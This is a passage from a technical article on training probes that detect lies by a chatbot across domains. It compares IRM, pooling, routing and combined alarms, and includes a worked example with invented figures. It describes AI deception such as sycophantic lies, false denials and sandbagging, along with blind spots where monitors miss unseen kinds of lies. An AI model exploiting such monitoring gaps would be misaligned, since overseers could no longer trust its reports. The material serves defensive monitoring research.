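minimise over Φ: Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ ( dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1 )² ]

Φ is the detector's score, R_e is its average loss in domain e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Every score is multiplied by w. If the derivative is not zero, scaling all the scores up or down would reduce the loss in that domain, so the detector is not the best one there.

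Suppose a detector must tell cows from camels, which are equally common. In photographs from one country, 80% of cows stand on grass and 80% of camels on sand. In the other country, both figures are 90%. The correct log-odds that an animal on grass is a cow are 1.39 in the first country and 2.20 in the second. A detector that uses only the background cannot give the right score in both, so it incurs a penalty. A detector that uses only the animal's shape incurs no penalty, because shape is the same evidence in both countries.

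IRM's central advantage, according to *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of IRM for text, is that it needs no information about the target domain. But it does need the misleading cue to vary. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes trained only in contexts where the model is expected to answer truthfully. In every training example, the true answer is also the one the task prescribes, so the data fit a truth probe and an obedience probe equally well. IRM could not separate the two kinds of probe however many such sources a team collected, but counterexamples like those von Klinski and colleagues used could.

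Having few domains also limits IRM. For a linear probe, each domain adds one equation that the weights must satisfy. With six domains and 8,192 weights, many solutions satisfy all six equations, including some that use cues.

### How these methods compare with ordinary pooling

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a test suite called DomainBed to compare ordinary pooled training with eight methods designed for unseen domains, including group DRO and IRM. The study gave every method the same networks and tuning effort, and trained 45,900 networks on seven image datasets, leaving out one domain at a time. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average.

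Later tests on text support this. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, compared the methods on sentences that many annotators had rated for sentiment, and reported leaderboard results for predicting the star ratings given by new Amazon reviewers. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Method | DomainBed average | Sentiment ratings | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
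| Ordinary pooling | 67.0 | 49.1 | 72.0 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 49.1 | 70.0 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 48.1 | 70.3 |

Group DRO did not help even the reviewers whose ratings were hardest to predict. At the 10th percentile of reviewers, its accuracy was 53.3%, compared with 54.2% for ordinary pooling. This is consistent with the large gains on birds and celebrities, because every test group in those datasets also appeared in the training data.

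A DomainBed dataset of coloured digits shows why IRM is hard to use in practice. The relationship between colour and label changes from domain to domain, which is the problem IRM is meant to solve. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings using data from the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. When they used the test domain instead, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. IRM can therefore find the stable feature, but a team needs target data to identify the settings that make it work. The team could also use that data for weighting or training.

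IRM performs worse when some labels are wrong. *A Language Anchor-Guided Method for Robust Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) tested IRM and ordinary pooling on data with 25% label noise. IRM scored lower in all five comparisons. In the worst, it reached 37.6% against 65.0% for pooling, with large differences between runs.

Newer methods do not clearly and consistently beat ordinary pooling. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks to compare pooling with eight recent methods for data such as video with sound. The comparison did not include group DRO or IRM. The best method for judging sentiment beat pooling by only one point (66.6% against 65.6%), but the best for diagnosing motor faults beat it by about eight (78.2% against 69.9%). The rankings also changed between tasks, so a team could not have picked the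 best method in advance. For example, MBCD did best on kitchen videos with sound and worst on motor faults.

Another way to look for stable features is to use outside knowledge of what should transfer. For example, *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* used a language model to pick the activation components. This approach needs only one source, but it depends on the language model's judgement and has been tried on one model.

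### Telling the detector its domain

When the right label depends on the domain, a detector that sees only the text cannot be right everywhere. Zhu and colleagues calculate the minimum increase in its error rate. Let γ be the smallest gap between the probabilities of the two most likely labels once the domain description is known, and let ε be how often the most likely label for the same input differs between two randomly drawn descriptions. The best pooled classifier's error rate is at least γε/2 higher than that of the best classifier that also reads the description. If the most likely label always has a probability of at least 90% (so γ is at least 0.8) and differs between descriptions 10% of the time, the increase is at least 0.8 × 0.10 / 2, or 4 percentage points.

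Their remedy is to put the description in the input, as some harmfulness classifiers do with the policy. On the sentiment ratings, adding each annotator's profile, such as age and region, raised accuracy from 49.1% to 90.5%. A detailed profile may nearly identify the annotator, so this gain may not carry over to new people. The Amazon test is less likely to overstate the gain, because all its reviewers were new. Each description consisted of 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings. Accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.4%, and the pooled figure has an uncertainty of 1.1 points.

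This design works on an unseen domain only if the description is informative and the detector was trained on enough domains to learn how to use it. The Amazon data had 1,252 reviewers for training. With only six sources of lies, a detector would have little chance to learn how a description changes the rule.

### Routing to specialists

A *mixture of experts* trains several specialists along with a router that decides how much each one contributes:

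r(x) = g₁(x) r₁(x) + … + g_K(x) r_K(x)

Here r_k(x) is the score from expert k, and the router's weights g_k(x) are nonnegative and add up to 1. *Hard routing* gives all the weight to one expert, while *soft routing* can split it among several.

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used soft routing for reward models in simulated robot control. Annotators compared pairs of short movement sequences, and the reward model learned from their choices. Its four experts share the early parts of a network but judge the combination of the robot's state and actions differently. A penalty keeps each expert's average weight close to one quarter. Without it, one expert became dominant within 1,000 training epochs.

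On six walking, running and hopping tasks with labels from 100 annotators, robots scored 77.4 on average when trained with a single-expert reward model, 81.6 with two experts and 84.3 with four. The gain was negligible when the same number of labels came from only 10 annotators, so the larger model size that comes with more experts does not explain it alone. Adding experts also did not help on tasks where annotators mostly agreed. On opening a door, the success rate was 80.8% with the single-expert model and 74.7% with multiple experts.

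However, this router's input includes only the robot's movements, not the annotator's identity. Two annotators who disagree about the same pair get the same prediction, so the error still can't fall below the minimum imposed by label conflict.

An unfamiliar domain causes a further problem. Because the weights must add up to 1, the router cannot reject every expert. The earlier example with six domains, each with a shared and a private feature, shows the consequences:

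| Design | AUROC, seen domains | AUROC, unseen domain |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled probe | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Perfect routing, one specialist chosen | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Perfect routing, equal weights when unsure | 0.94 | 0.71 |

A hard router sends an unseen kind of lie to a single specialist, and the feature specific to that specialist adds only noise. Averaging all six specialists gives exactly the pooled probe, so a router that weights them equally on unfamiliar inputs does as well as pooling. But routers often give one specialist most of the weight even on unfamiliar inputs, and recognising such inputs is an anomaly-detection problem. For example, a router may send a chess puzzle in a sandbagging test to whichever specialist was trained on games.

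Zhu and colleagues provide one real test with D3G, a method that trains a separate output for each training domain and uses the domain descriptions to weight the outputs. On new Amazon reviewers, D3G scored 71.8%, slightly below the 72.2% for ordinary pooling. Many of the outputs may have had too little data, since there were about 200 reviews per training reviewer.

### Combining the alarms of several specialists

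A team that cannot recognise the domain can run every specialist on every input and raise an alarm if any of them does. If ten detectors each flag 1% of harmless cases and their errors are independent, the share of harmless cases with at least one alarm is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

To keep the total false alarm rate at 1%, each of the ten detectors can flag only 1 − 0.99^(1/10), or about 0.1%, of harmless cases. This requires higher thresholds, which reduce recall. The table extends the earlier example of three unrelated deception features to different numbers of domains. It compares combined specialists with a single linear probe that adds all the features, both with a total false alarm rate of 1%.

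| Domains | False-positive rate per specialist | Recall, combined specialists | Recall, single probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95% | 95% |
| 3 | 0.33% | 90% | 49% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 82% | 14% |

Splitting the false-alarm budget lowers recall by 13 points with ten domains, but adding unrelated features together lowers it far more. Pooling would be better if the domains shared most of their signal, because the ten specialists would then be noisier versions of the same detector.

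Detectors that read the same activations probably make some of the same mistakes. If all their false alarms fell on the same inputs, ten detectors with a 1% false alarm rate each would have a combined rate of only 1%. A team should therefore measure the combined rate. One way is to convert each detector's score to its percentile on harmless data, take the highest percentile for each input, and set one threshold on that maximum. With 10,000 harmless examples, a 1% threshold is based on 100 false alarms, while each of ten separate 0.1% thresholds would be based on only 10.

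This design needs no router, but it covers an unseen domain only if at least one specialist responds to it. Adding a detector just in case also uses part of the false-alarm budget in every domain.

### A worked decision

The numbers in this example are invented. A team wants to monitor a chatbot for lies and can tolerate alarms on 1% of honest answers. Its training data contains 1,000 examples of role-play lies, 1,000 of sycophantic lies and 300 of false denials of knowledge. The team also expects sandbagging but has only 200 labelled examples of it. It reserves these for testing, so sandbagging is the unseen domain.

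**The team checks the labels** by writing down one definition of a lie and relabeling 100 examples from each source. The new labels differ from the originals for 3 role-play examples, 5 denials and 22 sycophancy examples. Most of the 22 are cases where the model changed an answer it had been unsure about. The team then relabels the whole sycophancy source, which changes 190 labels. A second sample after that shows 4 disagreements. The team also makes lies equally common in each source.

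The team trains every detector from the earlier five-way comparison except the one that used a reduced dataset. It also trains a detector on role-play and denials together, because those two sources transfer well to each other. Each of the three domains seen in training has 400 test examples. The table shows AUROC within each domain.

| Test domain | Specialist | All three sources | Role-play and denials | Only the other two sources | Prompted model |
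|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Sycophancy | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Denials | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Sandbagging (unseen) | – | 0.66 | 0.70 | – | 0.78 |

**The average can hide a loss in one domain.** Pooling all three sources makes no clear difference to role-play, helps with denials, which have the least data, and clearly hurts sycophancy. The mean AUROC over the three seen domains falls only from 0.96 to 0.94, but sycophancy loses 0.07. Each AUROC for a seen domain has a standard error of 0.01 to 0.02. Pooling only role-play and denials keeps the benefit for denials and avoids most of the harm to sycophancy.

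The next table compares the designs by their recall at a total false-positive rate of 1%. It assumes that scores are normally distributed and false alarms are independent, but a real team would measure recall directly.

| Design | Role-play | Sycophancy | Denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector for all three sources | 63% | 30% | 56% |
| Three specialists, alarms combined | 58% | 48% | 27% |
| Two detectors, alarms combined | 63% | 53% | 53% |
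| Two detectors, perfect routing | 72% | 63% | 63% |

One detector covers role-play and denials, and the other covers sycophancy. With their alarms combined, they raise the lowest recall from 30% to 53% but lower recall on denials by 3 points. Always routing each conversation to the right detector would do better still, because each detector could use the full 1% false-alarm limit. But the team can't tell in advance which kind of lie to look for in an ordinary conversation, so it combines the alarms.

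**Handling the unseen domain.** At these thresholds, the two detectors would catch only about 4% of sandbagging lies, despite an AUROC of 0.70 on sandbagging. Adding the prompted model as a third detector would raise this to about 8% but lower recall in each of the other domains by roughly 5 points, so the team decides against it. It deploys the two detectors, records sandbagging as a gap in its monitoring and starts collecting sandbagging examples for training. Once it has a few hundred, it can repeat the comparison with sandbagging as a fourth source.
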